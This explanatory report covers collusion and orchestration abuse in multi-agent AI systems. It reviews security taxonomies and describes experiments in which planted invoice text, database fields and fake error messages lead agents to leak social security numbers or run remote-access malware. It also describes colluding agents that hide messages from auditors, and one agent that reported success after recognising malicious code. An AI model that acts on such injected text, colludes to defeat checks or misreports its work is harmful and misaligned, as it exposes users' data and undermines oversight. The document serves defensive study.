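# Multi-agent collusion and orchestration abuse as AI security risks

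## What are multi-agent systems, and what do "collusion" and "orchestration abuse" mean?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools such as email, code or a database. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents interact by passing messages, reading and changing the same files, voting, or handing each other tasks. A developer may split a job among agents because its parts have to run at the same time, because it is too complex for one agent, or so that another agent can carry on if one fails. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. Eighteen months later, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reported production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. The foundation is an industry body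 that hosts open standards for agents and has an interest in their spread.

Collusion and orchestration abuse are two risks of multi-agent systems. Collusion is when agents cooperate, usually in secret, at the expense of the people they serve or of outsiders. Orchestration abuse is when an attacker takes over or misuses the system that coordinates the agents, or builds such a system to carry out an attack.

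*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts two agents as separate if each has its own address and the output of one can affect the other, even if both run on the same underlying model. A program in which one agent plans, criticises and verifies its own work counts as a single agent, however many steps it takes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which agents make decisions independently, may hold private information, and can adapt to what the others do. The looser definition is more useful for security, since an attacker can exploit a handover between two agents even if neither has much independence.

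### A company with four agents

Suppose a wholesale company uses four agents to process several hundred supplier invoices a month. The reader agent opens and summarises outside documents. The coder writes and runs small programs and can query the company's databases. The emailer sends messages from the company's address. The orchestrator takes a request from an employee, such as to check this month's invoices and write to any supplier whose total is wrong. It divides the request into parts, assigns them to the other agents and combines the results, but has none of their tools itself.

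When the orchestrator sends the coder to compare the totals with the order records, it delegates the task along with the permission to carry it out. Delegation can pass through several agents, and the reason for the original permission can be lost along the way. For example, the orchestrator's request to the coder might not include which employee asked for the comparison or why.

The agents also keep the plan, summaries and interim results in a common file. The system's shared state is the memory, files and plans that several agents can read or change. Unlike a message, which goes to one recipient at one moment, an entry in shared state remains and can influence an agent that starts work a week later.

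Topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with which. The wholesaler's system is a star, with the orchestrator in the middle and the other three agents in contact only with it. Other systems form a chain, a ring, a tree, or a complete network in which every agent can reach every other. Yang and colleagues explain that topology determines how far a harmful message can travel and which agents become important go-betweens. The shared file adds connections that the star doesn't show. The reader cannot send the emailer a message, but it can leave a line in the file that the emailer will later read. The orchestration layer consists of the orchestrator, the routing of messages, the register of available agents, the shared memory and the permissions.

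Agents and tools from different vendors need common protocols, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the roles of two of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, as when the coder queries a database. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados' *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, connects independent agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to find it and delegate tasks to it.

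Now suppose one invoice contains a line asking the software for the company's customer list. The reader's model receives its instructions and the text of the invoice as one continuous input. If it treats the line as an instruction, the attacker's prompt injection has succeeded. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only wrote something that the system would later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

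The title of that post refers to an older fault, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it because a database handles commands and data differently, and a program can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, wherever that text came from. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

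If the reader agent worked alone, the damage would be limited to what it can do with opening and summarising documents. In the team, its summary tells the orchestrator that the supplier needs the customer list before it can correct its invoice. The orchestrator adds this to the plan and delegates the export to the coder and the sending to the emailer, which both have the permissions they need. The list leaves the company although the attacker never touched the database or the mail account. Yang and colleagues trace the same route in what researchers call control-flow hijacking, where outside content enters, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches a coder or an emailer with privileges. Each step can look valid by itself, so the violation becomes clear only to someone who follows the request's provenance, the record of where a message, instruction or permission came from, along the whole path.

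Security engineers call a component in the emailer's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate permissions that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. The term long predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

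Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. His remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to write to it, so that the user's output could go only where the user had a right to put it. The emailer is harder to fix. It also takes instructions from two parties, the company and whoever wrote the text it processes, but a language model receives both sets of instructions in the same stream of words, which is why David C calls such models "inherently confusable".

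### Collusion

The reader, the coder and the emailer in that story cooperated but did not collude, because the company installed them to work together and none of them hid anything.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish collusion from miscoordination and conflict by asking whether the people concerned want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives coincide. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to act together. In the paper's driving simulation, a model trained on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and one trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict occurs when agents have partly different objectives and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making any other worse off. For example, fishing fleets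 may empty a lake they all depend on. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where someone had good reason to want them not to.

Collusion has no universal definition, but Hammond and colleagues find a common core in economics, law and politics: two or more parties cooperate, generally in secret, at the expense of others. The standard case is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. In the wholesale company, the reader checks the coder's totals against the original invoices before any money goes out. This check is useful only if the reader's verdict is independent of the coder's. The two agents would be colluding if they came to approve each other's errors and signaled to one another through notes that look ordinary to the employee who audits them (hiding a message in this way is called steganography). The company would then have lost its check, even though every note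 may be well formed and harmless to read.

When the same two agents exchange notes all day about the layout of an invoice, they are cooperating in the ordinary way. Whether an exchange is collusion depends mostly on facts outside the messages, such as whether someone relied on the agents to act separately and who is harmed when they don't. Several AI safety methods, such as having one model oversee another, depend on the models acting separately, and collusion would undermine these methods without any visible failure.

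The term "collusion" needs some adjustment when applied to software. A simple trading algorithm can hardly intend to collude, and competition law may not cover what it does. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which does not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for agents whose communication may look nothing like ours. Firms that fix prices must also overcome their incentive to compete, while AI agents may have compatible goals from the start and simply share a bad one.

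Agents can also agree without coordinating. If the reader and the coder run on the same model, they may misread the same smudged figure in the same way. Yang and colleagues class agreement with and without coordination as loss of independence, and for the company the check has failed either way. It is still useful to reserve the word "collusion" for agents that actually work together, because giving the reader a different model might fix a shared blind spot but would not necessarily stop two agents that have found a way to signal to each other.

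Authors also differ over where the purpose behind collusion comes from. Hammond and colleagues say it can arise in the agents themselves. For example, systems that set prices may learn that colluding is profitable, although no developer intended it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of two malicious agents, Mallory and Trudy, which carry hidden backdoors and exchange concealed messages on a public message board to deceive a user called Bob, without the board's overseer noticing. It seems sensible to count both as collusion, since the effect on Bob is the same however the two agents came to work together.

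### Orchestration abuse

Orchestration abuse is a looser term, and it covers two situations that have little in common apart from an orchestrator.

In one of them, an attacker subverts someone else's orchestration layer. The doctored invoice did this indirectly, by changing the orchestrator's plan. An attacker with better access could change which agent receives a task, which permissions come with it or what the shared memory contains. The other agents treat the orchestrator's output as instructions, so whoever controls it can use the whole team's permissions, including combinations that no single agent holds.

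In the other situation, the attacker builds the orchestration layer. An orchestrator divides an attack into parts and assigns them to agents, much as the wholesaler's orchestrator divides up the invoices. The target need not use AI at all. Hammond and colleagues and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues both list something similar, "swarm attacks", among the threats from multi-agent systems. These attacks overlap with collusion because the agents cooperate at a third party's expense, but the agents are doing what their operator set them to do, and nobody relied on them to compete or to check each other. Hammond and colleagues list swarm attacks under security, separately from collusion, which seems right.

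The most important contrast is between collusion and a subverted orchestration layer. When an attacker subverts the layer, every agent may be honest, meaning that it works as its developer intended and no attacker controls it. The company could test the reader, the coder and the emailer one at a time, find nothing wrong, and still lose its customer list. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that a system made of safe agents may still be unsafe. The failure still happens at a specific point, where the system treated a stranger's text as a company instruction. An investigator with good enough records can find that point, or cut the link between two agents and see whether the harm stops.

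In collusion, the relation between the agents is itself the threat. An investigator who examines the reader or the coder alone, or reads the messages between them, may find nothing. Investigators also learn less from cutting the link. Yang and colleagues class collusion among the effects that exist only as a relation between agents, so a fair comparison has to keep that relation in place and vary something else.

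### Where an adversary can stand

An attack on a multi-agent system can start from four positions in the scheme of Yang and colleagues.

| Position | What the adversary controls | In the wholesale company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the system | Content or services that the agents take in | Someone who sends a doctored invoice |
| User | An authorised way of giving the agents work | An employee who requests data that the job does not call for |
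| Member agent | One or more of the agents | A vendor that supplied the coder with a hidden purpose |
| Shared infrastructure | Components on which all the agents depend, such as the orchestrator, the shared memory, the message router or the monitoring | An intruder who can edit the common file or redirect tasks |

An adversary's position does not determine how much it can do. An outsider whose invoice gets into the orchestrator's plan may achieve more than an employee whose account has few permissions. A threat description therefore has to include what the adversary can alter, for how long, and which property of the system is at stake. If the adversaries are member agents, it also has to include how many there are, and that number is reliable only while membership is fixed. A guarantee that holds with one bad agent in four is worth little if agents can create more agents or strangers can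 join.

An attacker can try to subvert an orchestration layer from any of the four positions, and one who controls the shared infrastructure may control the layer from the start. Directing agents to collude normally requires control of two or more member agents. The four positions do not cover collusion that agents learn on their own, because it involves no attacker. They also do not easily fit an attacker who builds an orchestration layer, because that attacker owns the whole multi-agent system and the victim is outside it.

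## How do security frameworks classify these risks?

Security teams use threat taxonomies to plan tests, label incidents consistently and look for gaps in their defences. A team that works through a list is unlikely to test for threats the list omits. Cisco and OWASP between them publish three lists that cover AI agents. None has a heading for collusion, and only one has a heading for attacks on orchestration.

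### Cisco's framework

Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, published its framework in December 2025. The abstract of *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI threats into harmful content, tampering with models and data, manipulation of running systems, and "ecosystem risks". It gives two examples of ecosystem risks, "orchestration abuse" and "multi-agent collusion".

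The taxonomy has four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a method of getting it, a subtechnique is a variant of the method, and a procedure is the exact steps and tools. The first release contains 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, but no procedures, because they change too quickly for Cisco to list. No entry is named "collusion" or "orchestration abuse".

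The parts of both risks sit under several objectives:

- Prompt injection that passes through several agents comes under goal hijacking.
- "Multi-agent jailbreak collaboration" comes under jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Trusted agent spoofing, where an attacker poses as a legitimate agent or service, comes under impersonation.
- The introduction of a rogue agent comes under compromised communication, as does replay, where an attacker sends an old message again.
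- Permission escalation through delegation comes under compromised privileges.

This scattering results from sorting threats by what an attacker wants. Someone who takes over an orchestrator usually does so to get something else, such as customer data. Collusion fits even less well because it can happen without an attacker. Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high on their own, and the wholesale company's reader and coder could drift into approving each other's errors. The nearest entry for the reader and coder is jailbreak collaboration, but they would not have bypassed any model's safety rules.

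Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one method can serve several objectives. An attacker can use multi-agent prompt injection to hijack a goal, steal data, coordinate malicious behaviour, or gain the permissions of a more privileged agent. The labels are therefore a starting point for an analyst. The body of the report and its appendix also number some entries differently. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the body but goal manipulation in the appendix, which splits multi-agent injection into direct and indirect subtechniques. Two companies that exchange incident labels would have to agree on which numbering to use.

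Cisco released separate taxonomies for the Model Context Protocol (14 threat types) and the AI supply chain (22) with the December report, and promised one for agents shortly afterwards. The introduction to its public page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, describes agentic threats as part of the framework's single structure and does not mention a separate taxonomy for them, though Cisco promises regular updates to the taxonomy.

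Chang and colleagues also compared Cisco's framework with MITRE's, NIST's, OWASP's and the guidelines of AI companies on seven dimensions, such as content safety and supply chain. They gave Cisco's framework a "Yes" on all seven and gave none of the others more than one. On "multi-agent/tools", MITRE's got a "No" and the rest a "Partial". These are Cisco's own ratings, and several of the dimensions are also design principles of its framework. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, as it was mapping its AI Defense product to the taxonomy, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). The "Yes" for multi-agent coverage is generous, because neither of the two named ecosystem risks has an entry in the framework.

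### OWASP's two lists

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications. One of its two lists for agents has ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce with a line on each. Four of them bear most directly on teams of agents:

- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse:** agents act far beyond their intended scope, for example with leaked credentials.
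- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** forged messages misdirect whole groups of agents.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** false signals spread through automated pipelines and do more damage as they go.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** agents show misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

ASI10 is the closest to collusion because it includes concealment. But an agent can go rogue alone, and two colluding agents may each look normal when examined separately. Attacks on the orchestration layer could fall under ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack), ASI03 or ASI07, depending on how the attacker got in.

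Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the list as a response to real incidents and write that "these are not theoretical risks". Their announcement names an incident for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak for ASI01, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data. They name no incident for ASI03, ASI08, ASI09 (people trusting an agent too much) or ASI07 (insecure communication between agents), which is the entry that most clearly requires more than one agent.

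OWASP's other list is part of AIVSS, a system for scoring the severity of weaknesses in agents. Version 0.8 lists ten core risks, from most to least severe in the judgment of experts. The fourth is "Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation", in which attackers target weaknesses in how agents interact, coordinate and communicate. It covers tampering with messages, poisoning of shared knowledge, abuse of trust between agents, manipulation of the coordination mechanism, replay of old sessions, and false or outdated entries in the register of what agents can do. It also includes "rogue autonomy", where one unaligned agent influences the others to work against the intended goals.

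OWASP illustrates the risk with hypothetical scenarios. In one, attackers take over a customer-service agent that has administrator rights and send fraudulent requests to finance agents, which comply because they trust the sender. In another, a malicious agent registers in a company's directory as a data-validation service and waits for reporting agents to call it at the end of the quarter. In a third, someone copies the access tokens of a long-running software-deployment agent and uses them weeks later to insert malicious commands.

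All of these scenarios involve an attack on someone else's system of agents, so core risk 4 does not cover an attacker who builds an orchestration layer to attack ordinary computers. Cisco's objective for malicious applications comes closer to covering this case, since it includes mass automation and dedicated malicious infrastructure.

OWASP distinguishes core risk 4, orchestration exploitation, from core risk 3, Agent Cascading Failures, by saying that core risk 4 concerns "orchestration of intended behaviors, not erroneous ones". In a cascade, other agents inherit one agent's error, whereas in orchestration exploitation the agents coordinate as designed but serve the attacker. Two of OWASP's examples don't fit this distinction. "Harmful collaboration", in which agents that each follow safe and valid instructions together cause damage, appears under cascading failures, although no agent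 makes an error. It isn't collusion either, despite its name, because nobody relied on those agents to act independently. The examples of orchestration exploitation include a traffic system in which agents keep recalculating routes until the city is gridlocked, although this looks like a cascade.

Other categories overlap just as much. A malicious agent that poses as a trusted one appears under tool misuse, orchestration exploitation and identity impersonation. OWASP says some repetition is intentional because real attacks combine several weaknesses. That makes sense for a guide, but it makes the categories unreliable for counting incidents. Two analysts could classify the same incidents differently and disagree about which risk is most common.

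### How AIVSS scores an attack on an orchestrator

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of the severity of software flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. It then adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

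An assessor scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include how far the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, how long it keeps its memory and how much it coordinates with other agents. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

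For core risk 4, OWASP imagines an attacker inside the company's network who exploits a flaw in a central orchestrator, causing data leaks and unexpected deletions across all connected agents. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4. The orchestrator scores 1 on each of nine factors and 0.5 for its ability to modify itself, for a total of 9.5. The uplift is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.55. Without mitigation, the final score is 9.95, which rounds to 10.0.

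This score is the highest among OWASP's ten worked examples, but it is weak evidence that orchestrators are the most dangerous place for a flaw. Seven of the ten examples are in the "Critical" band, which starts at 9.0, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent. Each score also applies to one invented scenario rather than the whole category.

The presence of other agents hardly affects the uplift in this example. With the multi-agent factor at 0 instead of 1, the score would fall only from 9.95 to 9.89, because the CVSS score already includes the harm to connected systems and leaves just 0.6 of a point for all ten factors. The multi-agent factor matters more when the original flaw is minor. In OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually changes the goal of a single online assistant, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the final score is 7.1. Setting the multi-agent factor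 to 1 would add almost 0.8.

Mitigation has a much larger effect. Strong defences lower the orchestrator's score from 9.95 to 6.7, which moves it from Critical to Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences provisional. Its designers agreed on it among themselves, without field data, and intend to calibrate it once companies report how well their defences work.

### MITRE, NIST and Microsoft

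MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Its ATLAS catalogue describes tactics and techniques against AI systems in the same format as ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of cyberattacks. In December 2025, Chang and colleagues, who work on a competing framework, found gaps in how ATLAS covers the orchestration of agents and noted that it relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. MITRE can add entries at any time, but this reliance would explain much of the gap, because such a catalogue includes collusion only after someone has documented a case. Cisco and OWASP can list a threat as soon as someone has thought of it, so a reader cannot tell from an entry alone whether the attack has ever happened.

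NIST, the American standards agency, has two relevant documents. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that organises a company's work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not list attacks in detail. Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning does list them, and Chang and colleagues summarise them as evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and model theft. These are mostly attacks on a model, and neither collusion nor orchestration abuse is among them. NIST states that the taxonomy's terminology is not exhaustive.

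Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures refers to an earlier OWASP document on agentic threats, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team (a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses), a NIST scientist and a Cisco researcher also sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's Top 10. Shared expertise probably improves the lists, but it also means that an entry that appears in several of them is not supported by several independent findings.

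### Research schemes that give collusion its own class

Academic researchers have been more willing to treat collusion as a separate risk. Hammond et al. and Schroeder de Witt et al. both list it separately, and Yang et al. distinguish it as an effect that exists only between agents.

These schemes have room for collusion because they classify risks by how agents relate to each other and to the people who depend on them. The security frameworks mostly start from the attacker's goal or the weak component. A tester can check for replay by sending the same message twice and seeing whether the system accepts it. There is no equally simple test for collusion, because the answer depends on what people were relying on. That may be a practical reason to leave collusion off a checklist, but people who use the checklist then have no reminder that the risk exists.

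| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Collusion | Orchestration abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (Chang and colleagues) | The attacker's objective | In the abstract, but no entry; the nearest is multi-agent jailbreak collaboration | In the abstract, but no entry; parts under goal hijacking, impersonation, communication and privileges |
| OWASP Top 10 (Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | The most prominent risks | No entry of that name; the nearest is ASI10, Rogue Agents | Split between ASI01, ASI03 and ASI07 |
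| AIVSS v0.8 (OWASP) | The type of weakness | No core risk of that name; the nearest is "rogue autonomy", within core risk 4 | Core risk 4, for attacks on an existing system |
| MITRE ATLAS, as Cisco assessed it in 2025 | Tactics and techniques | Multi-agent coverage rated "No" | A gap |
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, as Cisco summarises it | The type of attack on a model | Not among the main types | Not among the main types |
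| Hammond and colleagues | How agents' objectives relate to each other and to people's wishes | A class of its own | Under security, which includes swarm attacks |
| Yang and colleagues | The adversary's position and the effect on the system | An effect that exists only between agents | Includes control-flow hijacking |

### A comparison of sixteen frameworks

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure how well security frameworks cover multi-agent threats. They wrote it in response to a NIST request for information, which suggests that the agency was still gathering material on the subject in 2026.

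They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. A generative AI model then used it to propose threats and explain how each differed from the known risks of a single model. A model required to give a difference will usually produce one, whether or not it is real. This process produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organised into 193 main threats in nine categories. They then scored 16 frameworks against these threats on a three-point scale and set an average of 2 as the minimum they would expect.

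OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the Top 10, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and also led on the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office led on development and operation. The weakest categories were non-determinism (mean 1.231), meaning that an agent may act differently when given the same input twice, and data leakage (mean 1.340). Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

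The abstract also states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This appears to conflict with the leading score of 65.3%, because a framework that covered less than half of every category could not cover 65.3% of the whole, whatever the categories' sizes. Both statements can be true only if they are based on different measures.

The most likely explanation is the scoring scale. If the three points are 1, 2 and 3, and the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum, then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the expected minimum of 2. A framework that covered nothing would still score 1, or 33%. Measured from 33%, OWASP, the highest scorer, got 48% of the way to full coverage, which is less than half. The two weakest categories got 12% and 17% of the way. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but it makes the claims consistent.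 If it is right, the 65.3% does not mean that OWASP covers two-thirds of the threats.

The list of threats is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues mention validation by "domain experts" in the abstract, but in the method section they describe a first review by one professional with a certification from NVIDIA, the chip maker. They also devote one of the ten parts of their technical description to an NVIDIA framework, and many of their threats concern the infrastructure that agents happen to run on. For example, attackers might force a cluster to repartition its graphics processors or falsify a monitoring tool's readings. General guidance on cloud security might cover some of these threats well, but an AI framework that leaves them to such guidance could get a lower score. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the last phase of their survey as still under way.

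This list has no separate category for collusion either. Related items appear under trust exploitation, such as agents that train together and develop "implicit 'agreements' to behave maliciously". The ranking is therefore little help to a company choosing a framework because it is worried about collusion. It measures how closely each framework matches this one list, which is useful for finding omissions but doesn't show that companies using high-scoring frameworks suffer fewer attacks.

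### The doctored invoice under three schemes

The choice of scheme affects what a defender does next. Take the doctored invoice that cost the wholesale company its customer list.

In Cisco's taxonomy, this attack is goal hijacking through indirect prompt injection in a multi-agent system. An analyst could add labels for data exfiltration through agent tools and permission escalation through delegation, but the main label describes how the attacker got in. Chang and colleagues advise companies to choose tests from the techniques listed under the objectives they prioritize, so the company would probably give the reader agent doctored invoices and check whether any agent changes its task.

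In OWASP's Top 10, the case belongs under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. The harm travelled through messages between agents, but it does not fit ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe that entry in terms of forged messages. Here the messages were genuine, since the reader wrote the summary and the orchestrator assigned the export. A company that filed the incident under ASI07 might respond by making every agent sign its messages, which would not prevent it from losing its customer list the same way again.

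The attack fits core risk 4 in AIVSS because it exploited the trust between the agents. The assessor must also consider what the agents were able to do. The emailer could send customer data to an outsider without anyone's approval, which counts towards the autonomy score. When the uplift is much larger than the original CVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting the agents' autonomy and tools and adding human oversight, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. The wholesaler could, for example, require an employee to approve any message containing customer records. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so this limit would be worth having even if the reader passed every test with doctored invoices.

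The choice matters more for the colluding reader and coder. A company could use any of these three lists to test for injection, forged identities and excessive permissions, and pass every test while the two agents kept approving each other's mistakes. Hammond and colleagues' scheme would give it a reason to ask which of its checks work only if two agents judge independently. The first would be the reader's review of the coder's totals.

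## How is the orchestration layer abused?

When the wholesale company lost its customer list because of the doctored invoice, each agent could have checked its input and found nothing wrong. Each handover involved something different that the receiving agent could not check.

| Handover | What the receiving agent can confirm | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to reader | The invoice comes from a known supplier and has the usual format | Whether one of its lines targets software |
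| Reader to orchestrator | The summary comes from the company's own agent | Which parts repeat the supplier's words |
| Orchestrator to coder | The task comes from the agent that assigns all tasks | Whether any employee wanted an export |
| Orchestrator to emailer | The file and the address come from that same agent | Whether the recipient may have the data |

Stricter checks of the same kind would not have helped, because the orchestrator could have proved to the coder that the task came from it. Only the request's provenance shows that the outgoing email originated with a stranger and used a permission the company had granted for letters about invoices. Yang and colleagues point out that origin and purpose can be lost whenever a system translates, summarises, saves or delegates something. The invoice's request went through three of these four operations on its way to the emailer.

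### The invoice attack in the laboratory

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) built and attacked a very similar team. An orchestrator directed one agent that queried a personnel database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when working for a user with the right privilege, so an attacker without that privilege could not get the numbers by asking for them.

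The attacker instead wrote instructions into a public field, the department name, and waited for a privileged colleague to ask a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. That query put the planted text into the database agent's input while the agent could read the private table. The agent fetched the numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on, and the email agent sent them. The access control worked as designed throughout, because the system was serving someone who was allowed to see the private table.

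Naik and colleagues ran this attack 3,000 times on each of five models, using ten versions of the planted text, and counted it as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked them about once in every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. The ranges cover three database sizes and attackers who did or did not know the database's structure. Hiding the structure barely lowered the success rate on Gemini but cut it by a half to two-thirds on GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked the numbers once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

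An attack with a low success rate is still a risk when many people use the system. If each employee of a 100-person company makes one query a day, an attack that works once in 500 queries will succeed about once every five days. However, the planted text often led to wrong answers to the user's question, so an attentive user might notice that something was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly without the planted text, but only 62% to 76% of them with it.

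Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt when it filled every role in the team, but the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini filled the other roles. GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker model, paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it on, which hid the instruction's purpose and removed suspicious wording that the orchestrator might have recognised. When the two models swapped roles, the attack failed completely in four of six conditions and needed at least 84 queries in the other two.

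Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on where the attacker wanted the data to go. In a version without an email agent, the attacker planted instructions to put the private data in the public table instead, and the model complied once in every 78 to 500 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to distrust suspicious email addresses during training, though they did not test this.

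### False status reports

In that experiment, the planted text contained a more or less open request for the data. An attacker can also leave out the request and manipulate the orchestrator's assessment of how the job is going.

An orchestrator has to react to what its agents report. If one agent cannot open a file, the orchestrator tries another agent or another method, and much of the usefulness of these systems comes from that flexibility. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit it by faking the reports. The paper distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the error messages and progress notes that influence which agent acts next. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker puts false metadata into a document or web page. For example, a file's text imitates an error message, the file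 agent relays it as the result of its work, and the orchestrator responds by handing the file to the agent that executes code. The paper describes this as laundering because the attacker's request then looks like a trusted agent's output.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, at close to their default settings. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ran CrewAI only with the two OpenAI models. In the main test, they used a web page to try to make the system download a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. They counted an attempt as successful if the code agent reached the point of running the program. For comparison, they also tried three older prompt-injection templates and asked the systems directly to do the same harmful thing.

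| System | How it picks the next agent | Hijacking | Older injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | An orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | An orchestrator without a ledger | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | A fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | Its default orchestrator | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | Its default arrangement | 45% | 0% | 50% |

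These averages are approximate. For example, the four models' separate rates under Round-Robin have a simple mean of about 77%, but Triedman and colleagues report 58%. The gap between the hijacking column and the older templates is still too large for this discrepancy to matter.

The Round-Robin result is surprising because the agents take turns in a fixed order, with no model choosing the next one. But each agent can see part of what the others have done, and apparently that was enough for a false report to steer them. How the attack was delivered mattered more. A screenshot of the malicious page, which has no machine-readable text, still worked in 27% to 36% of attempts on AutoGen, about half as often as the page itself.

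The effect of orchestration was clearest in systems running on GPT-4o. When a user asked directly for the harmful action, these systems refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. When the same request arrived as a status report, they carried it out in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework. Some refusals by individual agents had no effect. In one AutoGen run, the coder declined to write harmful code, so the file agent wrote some, added a comment that nobody should run it, and the executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coder recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

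Attacks meant to steal data through CrewAI succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the less capable GPT-4o-mini in all four comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini agents and a malicious local file, for instance, the success rate was 65% with the GPT-4o orchestrator and 42% with the GPT-4o-mini one. Triedman and colleagues think that a more capable orchestrator completes long sequences of steps more reliably, including the steps of an attack.

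They also argue that hijacking is different from indirect prompt injection, because the older templates almost always failed. But if prompt injection is defined broadly, as text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction, hijacking is one variety of it. The near-zero baseline shows only that three particular templates did not work on these systems. The success of the false error messages suggests that the systems could not resist prompt injection in general. Hijacking is new in that it targets the system's choice of which agent to call. A plausible report is enough to make the system call the wrong one, so the text doesn't have to persuade any single agent to misbehave.

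### Delegation and routing

An attacker who fools one agent can use delegation to reach permissions that agent lacks, as the sender of the invoice did. In the personnel database, the available permissions depended on the user, so the attacker gained the necessary ones by leaving the text in place until a user who had them came along. Yang and colleagues see the same failure in software-development teams, where content from one role acquires the authority of the next.

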